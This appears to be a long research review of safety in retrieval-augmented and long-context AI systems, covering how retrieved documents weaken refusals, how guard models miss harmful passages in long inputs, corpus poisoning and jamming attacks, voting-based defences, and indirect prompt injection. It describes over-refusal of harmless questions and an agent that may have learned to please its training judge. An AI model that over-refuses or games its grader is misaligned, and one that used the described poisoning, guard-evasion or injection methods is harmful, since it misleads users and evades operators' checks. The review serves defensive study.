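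A model's character may be less stable in real coding sessions than in these simulations. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that denies having preferences in a new chat but names a favourite programming language after a long coding session. That is a change of character but hardly a safety failure. Questions about parental leave are bounded, practical requests, which kept models in character, so drift is unlikely to explain what goes wrong in a handbook assistant. It is a more plausible explanation for failures in a long personal conversation.

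### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations could describe successive steps in one failure. When the employee asks about invented expenses and the retriever supplies the handbook's passages on expense checks, the task looks like summarising company policy, and being helpful competes with refusing. The model begins its answer without refusing, and its safety training has little influence on the words that follow. It then adds details from memory. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence by intervention, in particular by changing the page's topic and the opening words, but they did not follow a single request through all the steps.

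Attention and drift could make the first step easier in some models and conversations, but neither is necessary, because a single short document can weaken refusal in one exchange.

The harder disagreement is about what goes wrong inside the model. Fu and colleagues' analysis suggests that models often fail to notice a harmful aim they have to infer, while Yin and colleagues' suggests that some models notice the harm and comply anyway. Both can happen, even in the same model. GPT-oss-20b sometimes missed the harm and sometimes warned about it before helping. More reasoning may help a model that misses the harm, but a model that notices it and still complies needs training or another change that makes it act on what it notices.

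## What restores refusals, and do safety filters work on long inputs?

Extra safety training restores many refusals when its examples resemble the task by including documents or searches, though the published tests use small models. Filters are less dependable. On average, guard models that find about three quarters of unsafe passages in short texts find less than a quarter in very long ones. Splitting long texts into pieces restores much of the detection rate but causes more false alarms. Nawal and colleagues tried filters at several points and found that checking the model's answer removed most of the harm.

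### Training on long documents

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Their paper, *LongSafety*, first appeared in November 2024 and has the same name as Lu and colleagues' benchmark. Each example combines a long text, a question and a safe reply. In some examples only the question is harmful, while in others part or all of the text is harmful. They trained six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on this set, in 1,000 steps of eight examples each. In the two models they tracked, most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps, or 3,200 examples.

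The test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The four options typically represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the harm but replying unsafely, and noticing it and replying safely. After training, all six models chose the safe reply more often, by 3.4 to 15.1 points, and their average rose from 44.9% to 52.6%.

These options also help distinguish a model that misses harm from one that detects it and complies anyway. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B detected the harm in 63.0% of cases and chose the safe reply in 43.2%, or 69% of the cases where it detected harm. After training, it detected the harm in 72.4% of cases and chose the safe reply in 70% of those. Qwen2.5-7B improved mainly in how often it chose the safe reply after detecting harm, which rose from 73% to 87%. The same training examples therefore seem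 to have improved different steps in the two models.

Huang and colleagues argue that combining short safety examples with ordinary long-document training cannot achieve the same result. They tested this by training models on ordinary long examples mixed with four kinds of safety data. The table shows how often each model chose the safe reply.

| Safety data in the mixture | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
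|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety questions without their documents | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Full LongSafety examples | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The two standard short datasets helped little, which supports the argument. But the LongSafety questions without their documents produced over 60% of the full gain in both models (7.2 of 11.3 points for Llama and 7.6 of 12.2 for Qwen), so much of the benefit comes from the kinds of question and reply in the data. The long documents add another four or five points, which is not far above sampling error with 1,000 test questions.

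Oddly, training with the documents made a larger difference on a test of short attack prompts. Llama's safety score was 5.9% originally, 13.8% after training without the documents and 33.7% after training with them. The data without documents also kept only the last conversation from examples that contained several, so it had less safety material, which may explain part of the gap.

Choosing a safe reply from a list is also a different task from writing one. Five of the test's ten tasks appeared in the training data, but the models improved on the other five too. Their average scores on tests of general ability rose slightly. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

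### Training agents to search safely

A search agent can behave unsafely in its searches as well as in its final answer. Training a Qwen-2.5-7B agent only to answer factual questions correctly made it search more often and answer more harmful requests. Zhan and colleagues therefore developed SafeSearch, which trains agents for accuracy and safety together, using 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful prompts.

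For a factual question, the agent earned a reward for the correct answer. For a harmful prompt, its reward was, apart from a scaling factor and a penalty for bad formatting,

R = s + 0.01 × Σ 0.9^(t−1) × v_t

Here s is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe, and otherwise a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. The sum is over the agent's searches, where v_t is +1 if the query in search t was safe and −3.5 if it was unsafe.

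The helpfulness score is meant to discourage flat refusals. Without the helpfulness score and the search term, the agent gave almost as few harmful answers, but the average helpfulness of its safe answers to the Redteaming Resistance requests was 1.84 instead of 2.69. Without the search term, the agent answered 8.9% of those requests harmfully, compared with 2.2% with it, even though the term subtracts at most 0.035 points for an unsafe query. The agent receives this reward at the query itself, which probably makes it easier to learn which step went wrong.

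Seven months later, *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeSearch again alongside its own method. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B in both studies on requests from Redteaming Resistance (RRB), StrongREJECT (SR) and WildTeaming (WT). The WildTeaming prompts use tricks such as role-play to get past refusals.

| Version of the model | RRB, Zhan | SR, Zhan | WT, Zhan | RRB, Shen | SR, Shen | WT, Shen |
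|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 87.2 |
| Search agent, no extra training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 37.3 | 32.3 | 86.8 |
| Agent trained for accuracy only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 87.0 |
| SafeSearch | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 23.4 |
| COMPASS | – | – | – | 14.1 | 16.6 | 23.2 |

In Zhan and colleagues' own test, SafeSearch removed more than 90% of the harmful answers without lowering accuracy on factual questions. The agent became safer than the same model without search, partly because it learned to search less often. It ran searches on 21.8% of the Redteaming Resistance requests, down from 72.8%. The results were weaker for Qwen-2.5-3B, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming prompts.

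Shen and colleagues found a real but much smaller improvement. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the untrained agent 3 to 8 points worse than Zhan and colleagues' judge did, but it rated the SafeSearch agent 16 to 22 points worse, so a somewhat stricter judge seems insufficient to explain the difference. Zhan and colleagues appear to have used the same judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to reward the agent in training and to score it afterwards. The agent may therefore have learned to score well with that judge without becoming equally safe by another's standards. Differences in how the two groups trained the agent could also matter.

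The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more worrying because the agent gave more harmful answers after SafeSearch than before training. In Shen and colleagues' test, the untrained agent answered 16.4% of the Redteaming Resistance requests and 10.2% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully. After SafeSearch, those figures were 18.6% and 19.8%. Training for accuracy alone had raised them to 49.1% and 22.5%, so the safety reward helped but did not fully offset the effect of learning to search well.

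COMPASS supervises individual steps instead of relying mainly on the final answer. Shen and colleagues collected search sessions that led to harmful answers, found the first risky step in each, and had a model write a safer alternative. They then trained the agent to prefer the alternative at that step, at later risky steps and in the final answer. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell to 7.6% and 5.8%, close to its rates without search (10.2% and 4.8%). COMPASS used 10,000 training questions and prompts, about a ninth as many as SafeSearch. For Qwen, COMPASS had only a small advantage over SafeSearch.

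COMPASS dates from May 2026, but both models it tested are from 2024. The results show that developers can train small agents to search more safely, but not how much safer the same training would make the larger models that companies now use.

### When documents cause over-refusal

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse too much. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to harmless wording in the harmful requests used for training. A model can learn to associate that wording with refusing, and then refuse an innocent request that contains it.

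A model that retrieves documents may refuse a question because of wording in a document the user never chose. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested this with harmless questions from fields such as medicine, chemistry and law. Each question came with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

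The Llama model rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew. It was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry. Some of the replies counted as refusals may have been statements that the passages lacked the answer. The models had to answer only from the passages, and a set of only harmful passages might not contain the answer.

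Relevant documents make many models answer harmful requests, and harmful documents can make a model refuse harmless ones. In both cases, the model gives the documents too much weight when deciding whether the user's request is acceptable. Making a model more cautious in general would reduce harmful answers but increase refusals of harmless requests.

Maskey and colleagues' remedy changes the model's internal activity while it writes. They averaged that activity over harmless questions the model answered, did the same for harmless questions it refused, and used the difference between the averages, v, to adjust each step:

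h ← h + α × v

Here h is the activity at one layer and α sets the strength of the change. Over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% in Llama and from 4.7% to zero in Qwen. Maskey and colleagues write that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their results table covers only harmless questions. They also used some of the test questions to choose the settings that produced the most direct answers. A change that switched off refusals would score just as well, so the method needs a test on harmful requests before anyone relies on it.

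### Guard models lose a short passage in a long text

An operator who can't retrain a model can use a guard model to screen its inputs or outputs. In August 2026, *LongGuard* reported how well these filters work as the text gets longer. The test inserted a safe or unsafe passage into harmless Wikipedia text at five positions, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. It covered 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results.

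The table shows the percentage of unsafe inputs that seven of them caught.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
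| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 43.8 | 23.0 |

As inputs grew longer, detection of unsafe inputs fell by 50 points on average, while accuracy on safe inputs changed by only about one point. The guard models were therefore labelling more inputs "safe" rather than making more errors of both kinds. WildGuard is a partial exception, since 39.7% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable and counted as errors. The drop in detection varied widely between guard models. At 4,096 words, two of them had lost less than five points and WildGuard had lost over 70.

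Three of these guard models come from the same families as the judges Indira Saravanan and Fraser used, but those judges rated models' answers, which are usually much shorter than the inputs on which detection dropped sharply.

Detection could fall on long inputs because of the length itself or because the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of the text. *LongGuard* tests this with a control that fills the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. Between the shortest and longest inputs, detection fell by 17.9 points in the control, compared with 50.9 points when harmless text filled the space. This suggests that length alone reduces detection, but that more of the drop comes from dilution by harmless text. The control may slightly exaggerate the role of dilution, because repetition also puts the passage at the beginning and end of the input, where guard models tend to detect it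 more often.

The paper then follows the failure through six guard models in three steps:

1. Just before the verdict, the model's attention to the unsafe passage was 3.0 to 5.1 times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest. The text had grown 128-fold, so the models still favoured the passage, but not enough.
2. The margin between the scores for the two possible verdicts, m = score(unsafe) − score(safe), shrank. When m drops below zero, the model labels the input safe.
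3. Detection fell as the margin shrank.

Even after adjustment for length, attention correlated with margin (partial correlation 0.65), and margin correlated with detection (0.83).

The paper also tested two interventions, because correlations alone can't show that weaker attention causes the misses. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection in inputs of 8,000 words or more from 47.8% to 70.2%. Strengthening attention to the passage eightfold in the 5% of attention heads that picked it out best raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had no effect. Attention in those heads therefore affects detection, but it accounts for only part of the gain from hiding the harmless text.

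### Checking a long file in pieces

The obvious fix is to split the text, check each piece and flag the file if any piece looks unsafe. A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word handbook but 20% of a 500-word piece. For the six guard models in this test, splitting the longest inputs into 512-word pieces raised the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 40.2 to 77.5 out of 100.

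The price is that every piece is another chance for a false alarm. A 32,000-word file makes 64 pieces of 500 words. If the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless file is

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

The measured false-alarm rate was 14.2% for a 256-word input checked in one piece and 34.9% for a 32,768-word input checked in 64 pieces. It rose much less than it would if every piece carried a 14.2% risk, in which case the guard models would flag practically every file. Most of the 14.2% probably comes from the safe test passages, some of which come from benchmarks of harmless requests that sound harmful. Treating errors as independent, the other 63 pieces each added a risk of only about 0.4%:

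(1 − 0.349) / (1 − 0.142) ≈ 0.76 ≈ (1 − 0.004)^63

That result came from favourable conditions, because the researchers had already removed any Wikipedia text that a set of guard models flagged. A company's own files have not been filtered this way, and a guard model could easily flag a handbook section on fraud or workplace violence.

*LongGuard* reduces the problem by checking the whole text first and splitting it only if that check finds nothing, into pieces whose size depends on the input's length. On held-out examples of all lengths, this raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0 but also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. At the greatest length, the guard models processed 2.9 times as much text. The weakest guard models benefited most, and PolyGuard gained almost nothing on average across five test sets.

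An alternative that sharpens attention inside the guard model reached an F1 score of 76.4 with a false-alarm rate of 21.9%. It takes less compute to run but requires access to the model's internals, so a company can't use it with a guard model it reaches only through an online service.

Splitting a long input also works only if at least one piece looks harmful by itself. A passage split across two pieces may lose some of its meaning. Overlapping the pieces would help with that, but not when the harm depends on facts many pages apart. In Fu and colleagues' tests, models had to infer a harmful aim from separate pieces of information, and a guard model that checks one piece at a time can't make that inference. *LongGuard*'s tests used single, continuous passages, so its gains may not carry over to such cases.

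### Should a filter read the request, the page or the answer?

Even a perfect document filter would miss much of the harm, because harmless pages can also weaken refusal. When Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their web pages, it flagged 18.8% of those that opposed a harmful behaviour and 39.4% of those that enabled it. Passing most of the opposing pages is correct for a filter that checks only the page, because its input doesn't include the user's request.

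They then gave the filter the request and the page together. The next table shows how often it flagged 577 pairs, about half with opposing pages and half with enabling ones. In the last column, a neutral instruction to summarise the page replaced the harmful request.

| What the filter read | Harmful request | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Page alone | 45.6% | 45.6% |
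| Request and page together | 86.1% | 35.0% |

The combined check flagged none of 488 harmless pairs, but adding the page made the filter worse at catching harmful requests than reading the request alone. Checking the user's question before the search begins was the simplest method and the most effective for openly harmful requests like these. It would probably catch the employee who asks how to get invented expenses past the finance department, whereas a check of the handbook passages would find nothing wrong.

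The 35.0% figure is harder to judge. Nawal and colleagues treat it as a weakness because most of the same pages get past the filter when the request looks harmless. However, many of those pages argue against the harmful behaviour, and summarising them is legitimate. The filter flagged 27.4% of these opposing pages in this condition, which looks more like over-blocking. The more serious problem is that it flagged only 42.2% of the pages that enable the behaviour.

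Filtering an agent's searches has modestly reduced harmful answers. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, blocking unsafe queries lowered the Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers to the Redteaming Resistance requests from 32.4% to 30.5%. That agent had been trained for accuracy. When Shen and colleagues used a larger model as the filter and an agent without extra training, the rate fell from 37.3% to 32.2%.

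Shortening a page before giving it to a model reduced harmful answers, but they generally remained more common than with no page. Across six models, Nawal and colleagues counted 22.2% of answers as harmful without a page and 46.9% with one. Replacing the page with a 400-word summary reduced the harmful share to 38.9%, and supplying only its five most relevant passages reduced it to 45.4%. Both methods keep the page's subject, which seems to be what weakens refusal. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which gave slightly fewer harmful answers with summaries than with no page.

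Checking the finished answer worked much better. When Llama Guard 3 checked each answer alongside the original request, the share of harmful answers fell from 46.4% to 5.1% if the model had fetched a page, and from 24.6% to 3.6% if it had not. The filter removed almost nine tenths of the harmful answers in the fetched-page case, though Nawal and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference between 5.1% and 3.6%. An answer is also usually far shorter than the documents behind it, so dilution should be less of a problem, except with models that write very long replies.

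The filter wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable answers when the model had fetched a page, and 7% to 9% when it had not. All of these answers responded to harmful requests, so the rate for ordinary users could be much lower. An operator would need to measure that rate on harmless questions, preferably ones whose documents mention crime, drugs or weapons.

Safety prompts and separating the fetch from the request can both be used alongside an output filter. Yu and colleagues found safety prompts helpful but unreliable. With the fetch separated from the request, the share of harmful answers that got past the output filter fell from 5.1% to 4.3%, and the false-alarm rate fell to between 15% and 19%.

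## How can a few poisoned documents change an answer, and what stops them?

A poisoned document changes an answer when the retriever returns it for the question the attacker targeted and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the other passages. In tests on models from 2024 and earlier, attackers achieved both for most of the questions they chose, at first with five planted passages per question and later with one. The defence with the strongest guarantee has the model read each passage separately and then combines the answers by something like a vote. This can work only when passages with the true answer outnumber the planted ones, so it may fail for a rule that a company handbook states only once.

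### Retrieved, then believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* (February 2024) and tested them on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Text that ranked highly but did not support the false answer produced that answer 3% of the time. Text that supported the false answer but was not designed to rank highly still made up about half of what the retriever returned, and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Text that met both conditions produced it 97% of the time.

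In the main experiment, the attacker planted five passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the retriever returned five passages per question. The attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model, Google's PaLM 2.

| Question set | Passages in the corpus | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
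| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

A large corpus gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with passages close to the same question. The attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The attack is also hard to notice from a system's overall accuracy. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved the planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

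However, the headline figures come from a setup that strongly favours the attacker. With five passages planted and five retrieved, about 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions were planted. The 97% success rate therefore mostly measures what a model does when all its sources support the same false answer. When the retriever returned 50 passages instead of five, success on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high given that only about a tenth of those passages were planted.

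### One planted passage

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a case that is harder for the attacker, where one passage per question is planted and the other four are untouched. On Natural Questions, their attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time against four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, succeeded 52% to 75% of the time.

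Retrieving more passages no longer helped much, since the newer attack's success rate stayed about the same as the number rose from five to 30. Adding true documents to the corpus cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but the newer attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. One passage can evidently count for more with a model than several that contradict it.

The newer attack requires the attacker to know the correct answer as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because the attacker can usually get the answer by asking the system first.

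GPT-4o was only slightly harder to fool than GPT-3.5-turbo in these tests, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the attack success rates may not hold for current models.

### False, biased and missing answers

All the figures above concern questions with one right answer, and the researchers counted successes by text matching. Zou and colleagues also counted by hand and got similar rates (for GPT-4, 92% by hand and 97% by matching).

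An attacker may instead want a biased answer, such as a recommendation for a particular brand. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that wants its car to appear in an AI-written search summary. Bias is harder to measure than falsehood, and probably harder to defend against, because honest reviewers also disagree about cars and readers have no obvious fact to check.

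A third aim is to stop the system from answering. A restaurant owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or an employee might want to hide customer complaints. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and calls the planted text a blocker document. A jammed system replies that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. Users often see such replies, so they have little reason to suspect an attack.

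Using one blocker per question, Shafran and colleagues blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that six small open models had previously answered. The rate depended on the model, the retriever, the dataset and the type of reply the researchers aimed for. Blockers made for one of these models succeeded at most 19% of the time on the others. In a small test aimed directly at commercial models, the researchers blocked three of ten questions each for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten for GPT-4o.

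This attack needs more access than the previous two because the attacker must be able to question the system and keep editing the planted document in response to its answers. At the paper's settings, each blocker took roughly 5,000 queries on average. An operator could notice or limit so many similar questions from one user, though an attacker might spread them over many accounts.

Models that scored higher on a standard set of safety tests were more vulnerable to blocking, perhaps because the tests partly reward reluctance to answer. Maskey and colleagues' results on over-refusal, which involved no attacker, are consistent with this.

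### How realistic are the assumptions?

All of these attacks require write access to the corpus, which is easy to get when a system reads web pages, product reviews or customer feedback. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *DenialRAG* (2026), a later study of single-document attacks, assumes that the operator controls the retriever, the model and the prompt but not everything that enters the corpus. That assumption seems fair for a web search tool. It seems less fair for a handbook if the personnel department must approve every page, because the attacker would have to be an insider or take over an insider's account.

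On the open web, a planted page must also outrank its competitors. Shen, Imana and colleagues argue that this is difficult, particularly for several top positions at once, because search engines have worked against ranking manipulation for two decades. The experiments with ready-made corpora leave out this obstacle.

The attacker must also predict what users will ask, such as a question about parental leave, but doesn't need to predict the exact wording. The tests mostly use the exact question the attacker prepared for, but rewording it doesn't reduce the attack's success much. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each question before the search, their attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

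The last assumption concerns competition from true documents. PoisonedRAG's original setup removed nearly all of it, but there was often little to begin with. Zhang and colleagues looked at 50 ordinary questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer.

### Controlling sources and filtering odd passages

The most direct defence is to control who can add or change documents. If the personnel department has to approve every handbook page, it can reject a wrong leave figure before any model reads it. Records of where each document came from also let an operator remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. Neither measure helps when a trusted author writes something false, and no operator can approve every page on the web.

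Many researchers have therefore built filters that look for unusual passages among those the retriever returns. Some measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, and others look for a tight cluster of nearly identical passages. Researchers often report excellent results for these filters, but many of the tests are too easy.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences in October 2026. In eight, the poisoned test passages verifiably contained a giveaway that the original PoisonedRAG code leaves in them. In five others, the passages stood out by their length or repetition. A filter can do very well on such tests by detecting these giveaways instead of the attack.

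Kumar and Sahaym removed the giveaway from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them, but RAGuard, a published filter, missed 76.3% instead of 19.1%. In a medical corpus where the passages no longer stood out by length, the clustering step of another defence, TrustRAG, missed 82.7%, up from none.

They also show how a common measure, the AUROC, can hide such a collapse. The AUROC is the probability that a filter gives a random poisoned passage a more suspicious score than a random clean one. In the medical test, Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had a high AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages at the fixed threshold it used. The filter still ranked most passages correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A new threshold, set to flag 5% of clean passages, would have reduced the misses to 32.1%.

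An operator can't choose a sensible filter threshold without knowing how many clean passages it would remove, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report this for the threshold they used. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's clustering step removed 24.4% of clean passages. A filter helps the attacker if it removes a clean passage that contains the true answer.

Asking a language model to spot poisoned passages did no better against Zhang and colleagues' attack. The detector flagged 10% of the poisoned texts and 20% of the clean ones. It caught 95% of texts that carried explicit instructions to the model, but a false statement contains no instructions to detect.

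### Reading passages separately and taking a vote

In an ordinary RAG system, one planted passage can affect how the model reads all the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, May 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by giving the model one passage at a time. The model answers the question from that passage or says that it doesn't know, and the system then combines the answers, so each planted passage can change only one of them.

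For a multiple-choice question, the system can simply count. Suppose A passages support the leading answer and B support the runner-up. If an attacker replaces r of the A passages with ones that support the runner-up, the leader still wins when

A − r > B + r, which is the same as r < (A − B) / 2

Each replacement costs the leader one vote and gives its rival one, so it reduces the lead by two. With ten passages split eight to two, the threshold is (8 − 2) / 2 = 3:

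- With two passages replaced, the vote is 6 to 4 and the true answer wins.
- With three replaced, the vote is 5 to 5 and the attacker has forced a tie.

A newly planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. In the worst case, the lost passage supported the leading answer. If it already supported the wrong answer, the leader loses nothing. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the honest passages that remain and require the leader to be ahead by more than the number of planted ones. In the example, two planted passages leave at worst a 6–2 split among the honest ones, so the lead of four is enough. Three planted passages leave at worst a 5–2 split, and the lead of three is too small because it only equals the number planted.

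Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two methods for this. The first collects keywords from the separate answers, counting each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. The second has the model read each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, so a single passage has limited influence on the total.

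The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with ten retrieved passages, on 100 questions from each set. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. The last column gives the share of questions the system would answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage.

| Question set | Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, one PoisonedRAG passage | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
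| RealtimeQA | No defence | 61% | 9% | none |
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA | Next-word probabilities | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 57% | 33% | none |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | Next-word probabilities | 53% | 51% | 36% |

Against this attack, both methods kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. The guaranteed figures are much lower because they cover every possible passage, including those written by an attacker who knows how the defence works. On multiple-choice questions, where votes are easy to count, the guarantee covered 69% of questions for this model and 71% for Mistral-7B.

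### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The guarantee assumes that at most one in ten passages is planted, and it describes results on a test set. Calculating it requires the honest passages and the correct answer for each question, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular live answer is safe.

The defence usually reduced accuracy only slightly on short questions. The largest drop was seven points, for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA with the next-word method. Giving the model passages in groups of three removed that drop but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage then compromises its whole group. The losses were larger for longer texts. When writing short biographies, Llama-2-7B's quality score fell from 71.8 out of 100 to between 62.2 and 70.6, depending on the method. Answers also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to produce.

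Some questions need facts from several passages, and a model that sees one passage at a time may be unable to answer them. For example, if one handbook page defines a full-time employee and another gives full-time employees 20 weeks of leave, an employee needs both pages to work out how much leave to expect. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

Voting can't help when most of the relevant passages are planted. In RobustRAG's tests, the guarantee fell to zero once five of the ten passages were planted. In PoisonedRAG's original setup, all of the top five passages were planted, so every vote would go to the attacker's answer.

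The attacker can also win with fewer passages when few of the retrieved passages contain the true answer. Suppose the handbook states the leave entitlement on one page, and the other nine retrieved passages are about holidays and sick pay. The model answers "I don't know" from each of those nine, so they drop out of the vote. One planted page then ties with the true page, and two outvote it. Xiang and colleagues think no defence could solve such cases from the retrieved passages alone. For the handbook assistant, controlling who can edit the pages therefore matters more than finding better ways to combine them.

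### Contradictions, rankings and the model's memory

Shen, Imana and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RobustRAG, argue that RobustRAG loses too much information by reducing answers to keywords or probabilities. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, uses the separate answers only to choose passages, then gives the model the full text of those it keeps. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with passages the search engine ranked higher. RobustRAG ignores this ranking.

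If the contradiction checker made no mistakes, the system would keep exactly the honest passages whenever they were in the majority. With a fallible checker, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are planted and that the checker's error rates are low. For ten passages, two of them planted, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers. The theorem also applies only when the number of passages is "large enough", so for ten it is only a rough guide.

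Real checkers may not meet this requirement. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, their implementation of the contradiction check removed 42% of clean passages. Honest sources also contradict each other, for example when one page is out of date or reviewers prefer different cars. A defence that treats disagreement as a sign of an attack will discard some of these sources.

TrustRAG and another defence, AstuteRAG, also compare the passages with what the model learned in training. This can expose a claim that contradicts a well-known fact, but people often use RAG because the model doesn't know the answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests without documents, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 2% of the RealtimeQA questions and 10% of the Natural Questions, and Mistral-7B answered 8% and 30%. Newer models know more, but none will have learned a company's unpublished leave policy. If a model learned a policy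 that the company later changed, the comparison could favour the outdated figure.

### Attackers who know the defence

RobustRAG's guarantee covers attackers who know the defence, as long as they plant no more passages than its limit allows. Most other defences can only be tested against such attackers in experiments, and they often fail. When Kumar and Sahaym designed an attack against their own filter, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through, and they don't claim that the filter works as a defence. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, concludes that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had appeared to work. In one of its examples, document detectors missed up to about 96% of poisoned documents under an adaptive attack.

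The same thing happened earlier in machine-learning security. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that researchers broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by designing attacks against each one, and that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on an effect that better attacks could get around.

A test can also mislead if it counts only the attacker's chosen answer. In the undefended Llama-2-7B system, one PoisonedRAG passage produced that answer for 38% of the Natural Questions, while the model answered 33% correctly. At least 29% of the replies therefore contained neither answer. A defence could lower the attack success rate by turning more replies into ones with neither answer, without increasing the number of correct answers. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) finds that stopping the attacker's answer does not always lower the risk, and that the choice of measure can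 change how a defence is judged.

One adaptive test went better for the defender. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a layered defence for a system that answers questions about building rules. Three attacks tailored to its layers did no better than the ordinary attack. But one of them could produce a poisoned text for only 32 of the 72 targets, and another seems to have failed because it placed the false claim beside the true one, so it is unclear whether the defence would stop a more capable attacker.

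## Why do models obey instructions hidden in the text they retrieve?

Models obey instructions hidden in retrieved text because they receive everything as one sequence and have only learned cues to tell them whose instructions to follow. A model can treat text that sounds like a user's request as if it came from the user, even when the software has labelled it as a web page. The system must first retrieve that text, however, and an ordinary injected instruction almost never ranks high enough in a search of a large corpus. Researchers have managed to get injected instructions retrieved in laboratory tests and, in 2025, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies have since found real attempts on web pages and in phishing emails, but little evidence that any of them worked.

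### No separate channel for commands

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in material that a search application built on GPT-4 would read. One instruction made the application sabotage its own search results. Another, in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, led it to search for a further planted instruction. These worked examples show that the attack was possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed.

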